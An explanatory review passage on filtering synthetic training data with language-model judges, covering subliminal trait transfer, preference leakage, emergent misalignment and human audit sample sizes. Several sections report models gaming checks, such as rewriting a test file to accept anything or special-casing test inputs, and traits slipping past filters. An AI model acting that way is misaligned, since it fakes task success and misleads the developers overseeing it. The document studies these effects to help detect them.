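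A generator with a preference for dolphins might soften the insults, so the second judge checked for this. Gisler and colleagues inspected the paraphrases it flagged and found that 7, or 0.3% of all accepted paraphrases, weakened or reversed the criticism of dolphins. However, both judges came from the same developer as the generator, and nobody checked the fidelity of the full dataset by hand. Small shifts in meaning could have remained, but they could explain an 18-point rise only if they were common and both judges missed them.

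The large differences between animals are harder to explain. The 48-point result with numbers was for a preference for owls, but the same preference showed no significant effect with paraphrases. A developer who finds that a trait doesn't pass through one kind of data therefore can't assume it won't pass through another.

### Correct code that taught cheating

The filter can also miss a trait because it checks the wrong part of an example. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) describes coding problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong. A program could pass that test only by cheating, with a special case for the test's input. The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated 28% of the time.

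The researchers used a language-model judge to keep only honest solutions, then checked many by hand and caught two or three cheats the judge had missed. The final set had just 146 examples. A student model trained on these with the original instruction still in place cheated less often than before. Another student, trained on the same examples without the instruction, cheated more often, even though every solution it learned from was honest.

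The reasoning before the code explains much of this. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them and 20% noted that one was wrong. Trained without the instruction, the student learned to think about the tests unprompted. Other OpenAI models trained on the same data also cheated more when the instruction was removed than when it was kept, which suggests that the effect didn't depend on a hidden signal between copies of one model. The researchers hadn't tried training on the code without the reasoning, which would show whether honest programs alone could teach cheating.

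The effect also depended on how often the model cheated before training. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini cheated often, and training on honest examples reduced their cheating even without the instruction. For these models, learning from honest outcomes apparently outweighed learning to think about the tests.

### Agent logs without the harmful steps

Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, tested a more realistic kind of filtering. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 logs of an agent using software tools, some of which included harmful actions such as shutting down another program or opening files without permission. It then made a second set by removing the harmful actions from a copy of the logs, and a third by writing harmless logs for the same tasks from scratch. Dixit trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on each set separately, then tested it in a scenario where it could leak confidential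 information.

| Training data | Leaked information |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| ToolACE, a public set of tool-use examples | 7.3% |
| Harmless logs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless logs by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Harmful logs with harmful actions removed | 24.6% |
| Harmful logs, unfiltered | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful actions made almost no difference. But logs that were harmless from the start also raised the rate by 10.9 points, so only part of the 20-point rise can come from the harmful intent behind the filtered logs. The remaining 9.1 points are the better estimate of the effect that filtering failed to remove.

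Even those points may not be subliminal in the strict sense. Gemini and Llama are unrelated models, and cutting steps out of a log may leave gaps or an unusual choice of tools that a careful reader could notice. Dixit found no sign of malicious intent in the tool names but leaves open whether the signal lay in the wording or the order of actions. The evaluation also used only one prompt per scenario. The harm was narrow, since blackmail stayed below 3% for every student and none of them schemed in a separate set of tests.

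Draganov and colleagues (2026) looked beyond favourite animals and found that traits planted deliberately in synthetic data could also pass between model families and survive attempts to clean the data. This suggests that an unrelated student isn't always safe.

### Why an unrelated judge doesn't close the channel

An unrelated judge may catch visible mistakes that the generator would repeat. But subliminal learning depends on the relation between the generator and the student, which stays the same when the judge changes.

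When a generator with the trait writes all the data, every accepted example comes from it, however strict the judge is. Even an impartial judge can miss the trait, because it reads one example at a time and the signal may exist only across thousands. Suppose a generator without the trait writes numbers above 500 half the time, and one with the trait does so 52% of the time. Nobody could detect that difference in a list of ten numbers. With 100,000 numbers, the standard error is about 0.16 percentage points, so the 2-point difference would be obvious to anyone who knew the rate without the trait.

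Tang and colleagues found that such simple statistics can carry much of the signal in some models. They recorded how often each number came first in the biased generator's lists, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. Pythia students trained on the random lists still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, but OLMo students acquired only 5% to 36%. The earlier shuffling result for GPT-4.1 nano differed from both, so a check on number frequencies would detect the signal in only some models.

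A judge can also pass on a trait of its own, and using an unrelated judge may help with this separate problem. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral copy of Qwen 2.5 7B write number sequences and used another copy, prompted to love cats, to determine which were better. When the student trained on pairs of better and worse sequences, its preference for cats rose by 5.47 on the paper's scale. It rose by 0.90 when the student trained only on the better ones, which is closer to how a filter works. The experiment also exaggerates an ordinary judge's effect, because the researchers chose sequences by comparing the judge's token probabilities with and without the cat prompt.

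In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) removed that comparison and used a judge's scores directly as rewards. The students, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote invented words or numbers. The judge's preference reached the student at the usual statistical threshold in 17 of 48 combinations of student, text type and animals. The shifts were small, with a typical one changing the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%. They detected no transfer when the judge came from the other model family. A developer who switches to an unrelated judge may therefore keep the judge's traits out of the student, while the generator's traits still get in through the text.

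### Tracing the trait to particular examples

If reading the examples doesn't reveal the trait, a developer could try to measure how each one changes the student. Data attribution methods estimate this from gradients, which show how an example would change the model's parameters. If training on a number sequence would make the model more likely to answer "dog" when asked for its favourite animal, that sequence gets a high score.

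Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested three such methods on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, with three animals for each model. They trained separate students on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring tenths of the data and compared how often each named the animal. On their scale, 0 means the two students didn't differ, and 1 means they differed as much as a fully trained student differs from an untrained one.

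The best method, EK-FAC, scored between 0.25 and 1.30 in all nine cases when it ranked individual tokens. In one Qwen case, the top 10% of tokens produced the full preference for dogs. When EK-FAC ranked whole examples, the unit a filter would normally remove, its score was indistinguishable from zero in three of the nine cases. The two simpler methods had no significant effect in more than a third of the settings. Weckbecker and colleagues couldn't explain why a method worked for one model and animal but failed for another.

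A different technique did better on individual tokens. It looks for divergence tokens, where generators with different traits would write different things. These make up about 10% of the data, and preventing the student from learning from them removes most of the effect. Finding them requires comparing the generator with several versions that have other traits, which a developer rarely has. Attribution requires a list of answers that express the trait and a student that has already acquired it. Both approaches therefore suit a developer who already suspects a specific trait.

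### Finding a trait that nobody has named

Egan and colleagues tried to remove that requirement with a method called STIFLE. They have one generator write datasets for several tasks and train a separate copy of the same base model on each. The copies should learn different skills, but a trait of the generator should change every copy in much the same way, so the method looks for the change that is most consistent across them.

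Here is an invented example with three datasets, showing how far each one moves the student in two directions:

| Direction | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Average | Variance | Average ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0067 | 150 |
| Skill | 7 | 7 | 1 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 0.6 |

The average change points mostly toward the skill. Dividing by the variance makes the trait stand out because it barely varies. With many parameters, the same calculation is

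trait direction ∝ S⁻¹ × average change

where S is a matrix that records how the changes vary and vary together across datasets.

The developer can then amplify this direction in a student to see what it represents. In the experiments, students with the direction strongly amplified mentioned the hidden animal even when asked unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. Removing the direction suppressed the preference.

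Egan and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ten tasks, including number sequences, code, mathematical reasoning and news summaries. For each task, they estimated the direction from the other nine. They report that removing that direction eliminated the animal preference in every task without reducing performance, which they measured on all tasks except code. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) instead tries to identify the trait from a single student's parameter changes, without access to the training data.

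These results are promising, but they come from an easy case. The same system prompt produced the trait in every dataset, so the trait was unusually consistent, and Egan and colleagues haven't tested traits that appear only under certain conditions. The method also requires training several students and access to their parameters. It always returns a direction, even if the generator has no unwanted trait. A generator's ordinary writing style may be just as consistent across tasks, so a person still has to decide whether the direction represents a trait worth removing.

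## What do leftover bad examples do to the trained model, and would its evaluation show it?

Leftover bad examples can ruin the student or do it no lasting harm, depending on what they teach and how training continues. Developers often fine-tune a student on the accepted examples, then use reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks and is rewarded for attempts that score well, making similar attempts more likely. Reward hacking means earning that reward without doing the task.

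### When 1.2% was enough

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, gave models a set of numbers and a target, as in the Countdown arithmetic game. The model had to reach the target using each number exactly once. It received one file for its solution and another containing the test that checked the solution, and it could edit both. It could pass by solving the problem, or by rewriting the test to accept anything. The researchers tracked two rewards:

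proxy reward = 1 if the test passes, otherwise 0

true reward = 1 if the expression solves the original problem, otherwise 0

An attempt counts as reward hacking if the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0.

OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 attempts to train the student models, and it sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. The researchers kept the 15,599 attempts that passed the test, of which about 1.2% (roughly 190) were hacks. The filter was a program, so it had no self-preference, but its false-pass rate for successful hacks was 100% because a successful hack is by definition one that passes the test.

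After fine-tuning on this data, the students hardly ever cheated, so an evaluation at that point would have found almost no cheating. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began cheating within 100 steps and cheated in 96% of its final answers. Its ability to solve the problems declined as it cheated more.

Two comparisons suggest that the leftover hacks caused the cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to cheat after the same reinforcement learning without fine-tuning. When the researchers removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data, cheating stayed near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78% of the problems, more than with any other remedy they tried. They tested removal only on this model.

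Results differed for other models. Llama-3.1-8B barely cheated despite training on the same hacks. Two of the eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. One of those two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, cheated by changing the target number. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, which was also one of o4-mini's methods.

The researchers also varied the share of hacks in sets of 2,000 examples, using three smaller models. Llama-3.2-3B eventually cheated about 80% of the time whether the share was 5%, 10% or 20%, though it took longer at 5%. When the share was 5%, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B levelled off at cheating about 40% of the time, and Qwen2.5-3B at about 19%. When it was 10% or 20%, both reached 45% to 52%.

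The share of hacks in the training set seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B cheated less than 20% of the time after training on the full set, which had about 190 hacks, but about 80% of the time after training on a small set with 100. But the small set also gave it less practice at honest solutions. The experiment also didn't test a set with 0% hacks, which makes the Qwen2.5-3B result hard to interpret. That model cheated about 60% of the time after reinforcement learning alone, so fine-tuning on a set with 5% hacks may have made it cheat less.

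The cheating spread to ordinary programming tasks. On HumanEval, GPT-5-nano checked the solutions that passed the visible tests for tricks such as hard-coded answers. It flagged 3% of the passing solutions from the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 38% of those from the same model after both stages of training. Its verdicts agreed moderately to well with human judgments (kappa 0.60 to 0.81).

### When the next stage repairs the damage

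Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, found that reinforcement learning had the opposite effect. They used a program to insert realistic mistakes, such as a wrong operator or a forgotten step, into 10% to 100% of the worked solutions to GSM8K maths problems. OLMo-2-1B solved 43.6% of test problems within two attempts after fine-tuning on correct solutions, but an average of only 13.8% when every training example contained mistakes.

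The damage nearly vanished after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Average accuracy ended within half a point of the 60.7% reached by a model that had started from correct solutions, whatever the share of corrupted examples. The examples apparently helped mainly by teaching the format. A model fine-tuned on eight three-line examples with wrong sums reached 69.3% after reinforcement learning, compared with 35.0% for a model that skipped fine-tuning.

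The two experiments are consistent if reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour it rewards. The reward went to cheating in Countdown-Code and to right answers in the GSM8K experiment. Leftover mistakes are therefore less worrying when the next stage scores the student against known answers than when it relies on a test or judge that the student can exploit. But Misra and colleagues tested only one small model on school maths.

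Even without reinforcement learning, a worked solution with a wrong final answer can be useful because many of its steps may be right. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) found no significant difference between training on correct solutions alone and training on a mixture of correct and incorrect ones. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model trained on 1,000 unfiltered solutions outscored one trained on only the 421 correct ones among them, by 50.0% to 43.3% on one maths competition and 53.3% to 33.3% on another. This shows that strict filtering can make the trained model worse, but not that mistakes help, since the filtered set was less than half as large and had lost many of the long attempts at hard problems.

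### Harmful examples and hidden effects

A model trained on insecure code or dangerous advice can also start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different shares of bad ones. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, while insecure code had to make up 75% of the data.

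With only 5% bad examples, the model still scored 0% for misalignment on the evaluation, but a pattern in its internal activity that the researchers link to toxic characters had already become more active. Developers need access to the model's internals to look for such a pattern.

Ordinary questions can also miss bad behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked what to do if bored on a road trip. When the question mentioned a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

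The effect was larger when insecure code was mixed with harmless conversations. In the table, the coding prompt is an instruction to format the answer as Python text, a format that resembles the harmful training data.

| Student | Insecure code in the data | Misaligned answers, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 43.3% |

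Without the coding prompt, the misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mixture with up to 90% insecure code. Some misalignment appeared with the coding prompt even when insecure code made up only 5% of the data. A developer who diluted the bad examples and then ran the usual questions without that prompt would conclude that the misalignment was gone.

Training on good data afterwards can also leave misbehavior that an evaluation misses. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned model on a little over a hundred examples of secure code, which nearly eliminated misalignment on their own evaluation. Dubiński and colleagues trained misaligned models on up to 10,000 harmless conversations, but the models still misbehaved when a prompt contained code-related cues.

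These experiments don't support a single safe percentage of bad examples. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that some harmful examples cause more misalignment than others, so two datasets with the same share of harmful examples can have different effects. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, tried to find a threshold by fine-tuning GPT-4o on data that was 10% to 90% correct. They call the damage from 10% to 25% incorrect data dramatic in their abstract but insignificant in their results section. Their result for 100% correct data comes from GPT-4o without fine-tuning, so the comparison can't separate the effect of wrong examples from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

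| Study | Student | Leftover material | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khalifa and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Hacked tests | 1.2% | Cheated 96% of the time after reinforcement learning |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Hacked tests | 1.2% | Almost no cheating |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Subtly wrong health advice | 25% | Mild misalignment |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Insecure code | 75% | Mild misalignment |
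| Dubiński and colleagues | GPT-4o | Poisonous fish recipes | 20% | Misaligned only when the question mentioned fish or the sea |
| Misra and colleagues | OLMo-2-1B | Wrong maths solutions | 100% | Large loss, then nearly full recovery after reinforcement learning |

In the audits described earlier, about 5% to 13% of the accepted examples were bad. Most of these had ordinary faults, so the maths results are a closer comparison than the hacking results. But if an audit reports only the total, 1% of the examples could teach cheating without readers knowing.

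### What happens over several rounds?

When the student becomes the next generator, leftovers from one round can affect the next. Filtering multiplies the odds of a bad example by b ÷ g, the judge's false-pass rate divided by the share of good examples it keeps. Let k be the factor by which training changes those odds, so that k is above 1 if the student makes a mistake more often than its training data did. Then, in each round,

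new odds = old odds × k × (b ÷ g)

Suppose k is 1.5 and the judge keeps 90% of good examples and 10% of bad ones. The odds of the mistake fall to a sixth of their previous value each round, and it soon disappears. If the judge shares the mistake, it accepts those examples as readily as good ones, and the odds grow by half each round. A mistake in 1% of the data would reach about 7% after five rounds. This calculation ignores new mistakes and assumes k stays constant, which it wouldn't in real training.

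Measurements of this process in language models are hard to find, so the evidence is indirect. *LLM Amplifies Self-Bias in Self-Refinement* (Xu et al., 2024) found that a model's bias towards its own output grows when it repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own answer. However, the model itself doesn't change during that related process.

Some newer studies retrain models on selected output, but none of them has a language model judging data for its own successor. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026), two image generators were trained repeatedly on real and curated images. Their pictures drifted toward warm colours, and the drift came sooner when more of one generator's data was curated. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) found that selecting by two balanced preferences preserved variety, while strongly one-sided selection reduced it. Both results suggest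 that the effects of a consistent preference in selection can build up over rounds, but neither shows how quickly a lenient judge's mistakes would accumulate.

Retraining the judge between rounds may not remove its bias either. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that models trained to score answers scored different words higher depending on whether they were built on Llama or Gemma. More training on preference data narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

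### A judge that favours its relative's student

The final evaluation can be biased even if the judge never scores its own or a sibling model's output. Li and colleagues call it preference leakage when a judge overrates a student model because the judge is related to the model that wrote the student's training data. The student can come from a different company than the judge.

In one experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B were trained on each set of answers. The three generators then acted as judges, comparing pairs of the trained models on Arena-Hard, which has 500 difficult questions, and AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 questions.

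For students i and j, whose generators also act as the two judges, the preference leakage score is

score = ½ × [(Wᵢ − Aᵢ) ÷ Aᵢ + (Wⱼ − Aⱼ) ÷ Aⱼ]

Wᵢ is student i's win rate when its own generator is the judge, and Aᵢ is its average win rate with both judges. Here are the results for two Mistral students on AlpacaEval:

| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
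| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| Average | 45.95% | 54.05% |

Each student wins when its own generator is the judge, doing 9.15 points better than its average. Dividing that gain by each student's average gives 19.9% and 16.9%, and the score is the mean of the two, 18.4%.

| Generators and judges | Student | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | Mistral-7B | 28.7% | 18.4% |
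| GPT-4o and Gemini | Qwen-2.5-14B | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama and Gemini | Mistral-7B | 13.1% | 19.8% |
| Llama and Gemini | Qwen-2.5-14B | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | Mistral-7B | −1.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | Qwen-2.5-14B | 1.0% | 2.3% |

GPT-4o and Llama may still be biased judges despite their near-zero scores. The score measures how much two judges disagree about a pair of students, so it would also be zero if both judges overrated both students. A high score doesn't show which judge is biased. In a check with human labels on 100 questions, Gemini favoured its students most and Llama least.

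The researchers then tested the three kinds of relation with Mistral students. For inheritance, they took the students trained on GPT-4o's and Gemini's text, had them write new training data, and trained new Mistral students on it. For family relations, they kept GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash as generators but used other GPT and Gemini models as judges.

| Relation between generator and judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
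|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's text, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's text, new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, close versions | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, older judges | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

The inheritance results matter for repeated rounds of training because the advantage judges gave to models in their own line survived a second generation almost intact. Using a close sibling as the judge reduced the score by more than half, but not to zero. The older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, may have low scores partly because they often can't tell two answers apart, which gives them less opportunity to favour one.

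Preference leakage also grew with the share of synthetic data. Li and colleagues tested synthetic shares of 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%, filling the rest of the 30,000-example training set with human-written text or text from other models. They found no clear level below which the leakage disappeared.

A result on preference training is more relevant to filters, because GPT-4o and Gemini only chose the better of two existing answers and wrote none of them. The average score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when they wrote the text. A judge's choices can apparently pass some of its preferences to the student, but the generator's writing passes on much more.

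When asked whether a response came from one of their students (models trained on their data), the judges did no better than guessing. A small classifier could still tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time, so the training had left detectable features. When another model rewrote the responses to remove their style, the bias score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Much of the bias therefore seems to come from style, though the rewriting may have changed more than style.

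These judges date from 2024 or earlier. *RankJudge* (2026) tested 21 newer judges on conversations written by GPT-5.5, then repeated the test with conversations written by Claude Opus 4.7. After the switch, GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh, and Claude Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. This shows that the choice of generator can still distort an evaluation, though it isn't preference leakage in the strict sense because the models were being ranked as judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote neither set, ranked first both times.

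### One family in every role

A developer who uses one model family to write the data, filter it and evaluate the student may never see the filter's mistakes. In an invented example, two students answer 1,000 test questions. Student A learned from data with leftover mistakes, and Student B from clean data. The judge makes the same mistakes, so it marks them as correct. It also accepts 30% of other wrong answers.

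| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 880 | 920 |
| Wrong because of leftovers | 40 | 0 |
| Wrong for other reasons | 80 | 80 |
| Marked correct by the judge | 944 | 944 |

Student B is really 4 points better, but both students score 94.4%. If the judge also preferred the style of the training data, both scores might rise without showing the difference. An answer key, or a judge that didn't share the mistakes, would show it.

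Separate experiments support each part of this argument. Judges accept many mistakes they would also make, leftover examples can change a student's behaviour, and related judges can favour a student because of its training data. The claim that these effects combine when language models from one family fill every role is an inference. Li and colleagues didn't vary how they filtered their data, and their main scores don't show whether a judge overlooked particular errors.

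Countdown-Code shows the whole chain, with a program in place of the language-model judge. The researchers used the same test to select the training examples and to reward the student model. If they had also used it for the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would have scored at least 96%, although it legitimately solved no more than about 4% of the problems.

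## How much of the data must people still read?

How much people must read depends on what they want to find out, and hardly at all on the size of the dataset. A random sample of 300 examples is about as informative for a dataset of 50,000 as for one of 5 million. People need to read a few hundred accepted examples to show that leftover contamination is below about 1%, and nearly 2,000 to measure it. They may need to read 13,000 to compare how much contamination two judges leave behind.

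### Ruling out a large problem

Suppose people read n random accepted examples and find nothing wrong. If the true share of bad examples is r, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − r)ⁿ. The largest share that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which is approximately r = 3 ÷ n

If people read a sample of 300 examples and find no defects, they can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the data is defective. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To lower that bound to 0.1%, people would have to read 3,000 examples and find no defects.

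A few defects don't make the sample useless, but they raise the bound:

| Defects found in 300 examples | Share is below, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 2.6% |

Readers who find a bad example can't delete it and then use the bound in the first row, because the example represents others they didn't read. They also need to fix the sample size in advance, since stopping when the count looks good gives bounds that are too low.

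The rule of three assumes that readers notice every defect. If they notice only a share s, the bound becomes 3 ÷ (n × s). If readers who spot 70% of defects find none in 300 examples, the bound is 1.4% instead of 1%.

In the arithmetic-game experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, cheating solutions made up 1.2% of the training data, and one model later cheated almost all the time. Someone who read 300 random examples from that data would have found no cheating 2.7% of the time if they recognized every cheat, and 8% of the time if they missed three in ten.

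### Measuring the share, and comparing two judges

An estimate takes more reading than a bound. For a share p and a margin of error d, the usual 95% formula is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Estimating a share of 1.2% to within half a percentage point requires reading 1,822 examples (3.84 × 0.01186 ÷ 0.000025). A sensible plan would allow about 1,850.

Comparisons take more still, because both numbers are uncertain. Suppose one judge leaves 1.2% contamination and another 1.8%, as in the earlier example of a judge with a false-pass rate of 10% and a more lenient one with 15%. With separate samples, an 80% chance of detecting the difference and the usual 5% threshold, the number per judge is

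n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

To distinguish a judge whose accepted examples are 1.2% bad from one whose accepted examples are 1.8% bad, people would have to read about 6,440 accepted examples per judge. Nearly all of them would be good and would do little to show which judge is more lenient.

If every example is already known to be bad, the same formula gives about 680 examples per judge, because the two judges then accept 10% and 15% of them, a gap of 5 percentage points instead of 0.6.

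| Question | Examples needed | Reading time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Is the leftover share below about 1%? | 300 accepted | 10 hours |
| What is the share, to within half a point? | 1,850 accepted | 62 hours |
| Which judge leaves less, at 1.2% and 1.8%? | 13,000 accepted | 433 hours |
| Which judge passes fewer bad examples, at 10% and 15%? | 1,360 known bad | 45 hours, or less if a program supplies the labels |

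Having both judges grade the same bad examples usually reduces the number further. If both judges accept the same 5% of the examples, only the stricter one accepts another 5%, and only the more lenient one accepts another 10%, about 470 examples are enough for the whole comparison.

### Building a set of known defects

It therefore makes sense for a developer to collect bad examples and keep them. If 10% of candidates are bad, people have to read about 4,700 candidates to find 470 bad ones, but the developer can reuse that set for every new judge or prompt. Some bad examples also take less work to find or make. A program can identify wrong answers to problems with known solutions, and a developer can plant faults in good examples, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did.

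The bad examples should come from the generator whose output the judge will filter. In the code tests by Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5 passed its own failures far more often than other models' failures. A test set containing only other models' mistakes would have made GPT-5 look like an excellent filter for its own code. The set also needs enough examples of each important fault, since a judge may catch some kinds far more often than others. If the developer tunes the judge's prompt on some of the examples, the final test needs different ones.

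The set of known-bad examples can also be used in the leftover formula from earlier. People could label 400 random candidates to estimate what share are bad and what share of the good ones the judge keeps, then use 680 known-bad examples to estimate the false-pass rate. If 10% of candidates are bad and the judge keeps 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, the resulting estimate of contamination would run from about 0.8% to 1.8%. This takes about 1,080 labels and is roughly as precise as reading 1,850 accepted examples. It works only if the known defects are as hard to spot as the natural ones, and planted faults may be easier.

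Developers can even estimate the share of bad candidates without reading a random sample. If a judge accepts a share A of all candidates, a share g of good ones and a share b of bad ones, then

share of bad candidates = (g − A) ÷ (g − b)

If a judge accepts 82% of all candidates, including 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, then 10% of the candidates were bad. This estimate is sensitive to small errors in the acceptance rates. If the judge actually accepts 88% of good candidates, the estimate falls to 7.7%, and if it accepts 92%, the estimate rises to 12.2%.

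Several recent methods use a judge's error rates similarly. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates them on a small set of human labels, then adjusts a statistical test to limit false conclusions caused by uncertainty about the judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds a version for judges whose reliability varies with the kind of output. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that a corrected judge gives more precise results than human labels alone only for some combinations of judge accuracy and true score. All three methods were designed for evaluating models, so they assume that the labelled examples resemble those the judge will score. A developer who changes the generator therefore has to collect new labels.

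### Can a judge replace a human annotator?

Another approach is to test whether the judge is good enough to replace a human reader. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that requires at least three people to label the same examples, usually 50 to 100 of them.

The test leaves out one person at a time. For each example, it compares how well that person and the judge agree with the remaining people. It then counts how often the judge does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the judge. The judge beats that person if

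person's rate − judge's rate < ε

by a statistically significant amount. The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of using a model. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. If the judge beats at least half of the people, after a correction for running several tests, it passes.

They tried this on ten datasets with six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. No model passed on MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' answers, a task closer to a judge's usual work than most of the others. Nearly every model they examined passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05.

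For a filter, the test in its standard form has a serious weakness. Suppose 10 of 100 examples are bad and all three people label every one correctly. A judge that accepts everything still agrees with them on the 90 good examples. Here it is beside an invented judge that catches 8 of the 10 bad examples but wrongly rejects 10 good ones:

| | Ordinary judge | Judge that accepts everything |
|---|---|---|
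| Bad examples accepted | 2 | 10 |
| Good examples rejected | 10 | 0 |
| Judge and person do equally well | 88 | 90 |
| Person does better | 12 | 10 |
| Person's rate − judge's rate | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Test statistic with ε = 0.2 | −2.4 | −3.3 |

Values below about −2 count as a win, so both judges pass. The judge that accepts everything gets the better result, even though its false-pass rate is 100% and the other judge's is 20%.

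Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this problem and found a version of it in one dataset. People gave 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency, and the small model Mistral-7B passed the test on that measure because its scores were skewed the same way. The paper's correction gives rare labels more weight, so good and bad examples count equally. The judge that accepts everything then trails by 0.5 and fails. But the correction needs enough bad examples. At 1.2% contamination, 100 random accepted examples would contain about one bad example, so a developer would again need a set of known defects.

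Even with the correction, a judge can pass without being accurate, because passing means only that it labels about as well as one of these people would, minus the allowance. Calderon and colleagues warn that weak or inconsistent annotators make the test easier to pass, and ask researchers to report how well the annotators agreed with one another.

### Combining a judge with a human sample

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, argues against discarding human labels after using them to approve a judge. In her two-stage design, the judge rates every example and people rate a random subset. The judge's ratings are used to predict human ratings for the whole set, and the final estimate corrects that prediction by the average difference between actual and predicted human ratings on the subset.

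For instance, if the judge predicts that 3% of the whole set is bad, but its prediction is 1.8 points too high on the examples that people read, the corrected estimate is 1.2%. A poor judge makes the correction noisier but doesn't bias the estimate, because the researcher chooses the examples people read at random, with a known probability for each.

The saving depends on R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings can predict. Let n* be the number of human ratings needed without a judge and N the number of examples that the judge rates. Kim's variance formula gives the number that people must read as

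n = N ÷ [1 + (N ÷ n* − 1) ÷ (1 − R²)]

Her examples show how much depends on R²:

| Needed without a judge | R² | Rated by the judge | Read by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 200 | 95 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 400 | 92 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 200 | 33 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 400 | 25 |
| 200 | 0.7 | 2,000 | 65 |

People must still read at least n* × (1 − R²) examples, no matter how many the judge rates. In the last row, that minimum is 60.

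The design assumes that human ratings are correct and that everyone agrees on what they measure. It also needs an estimate of R² from a pilot study. If the pilot overestimates R², people will read too few examples.

### Why the saving is small when bad examples are rare

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, found that no such correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. The reduction in their experiments was even smaller.

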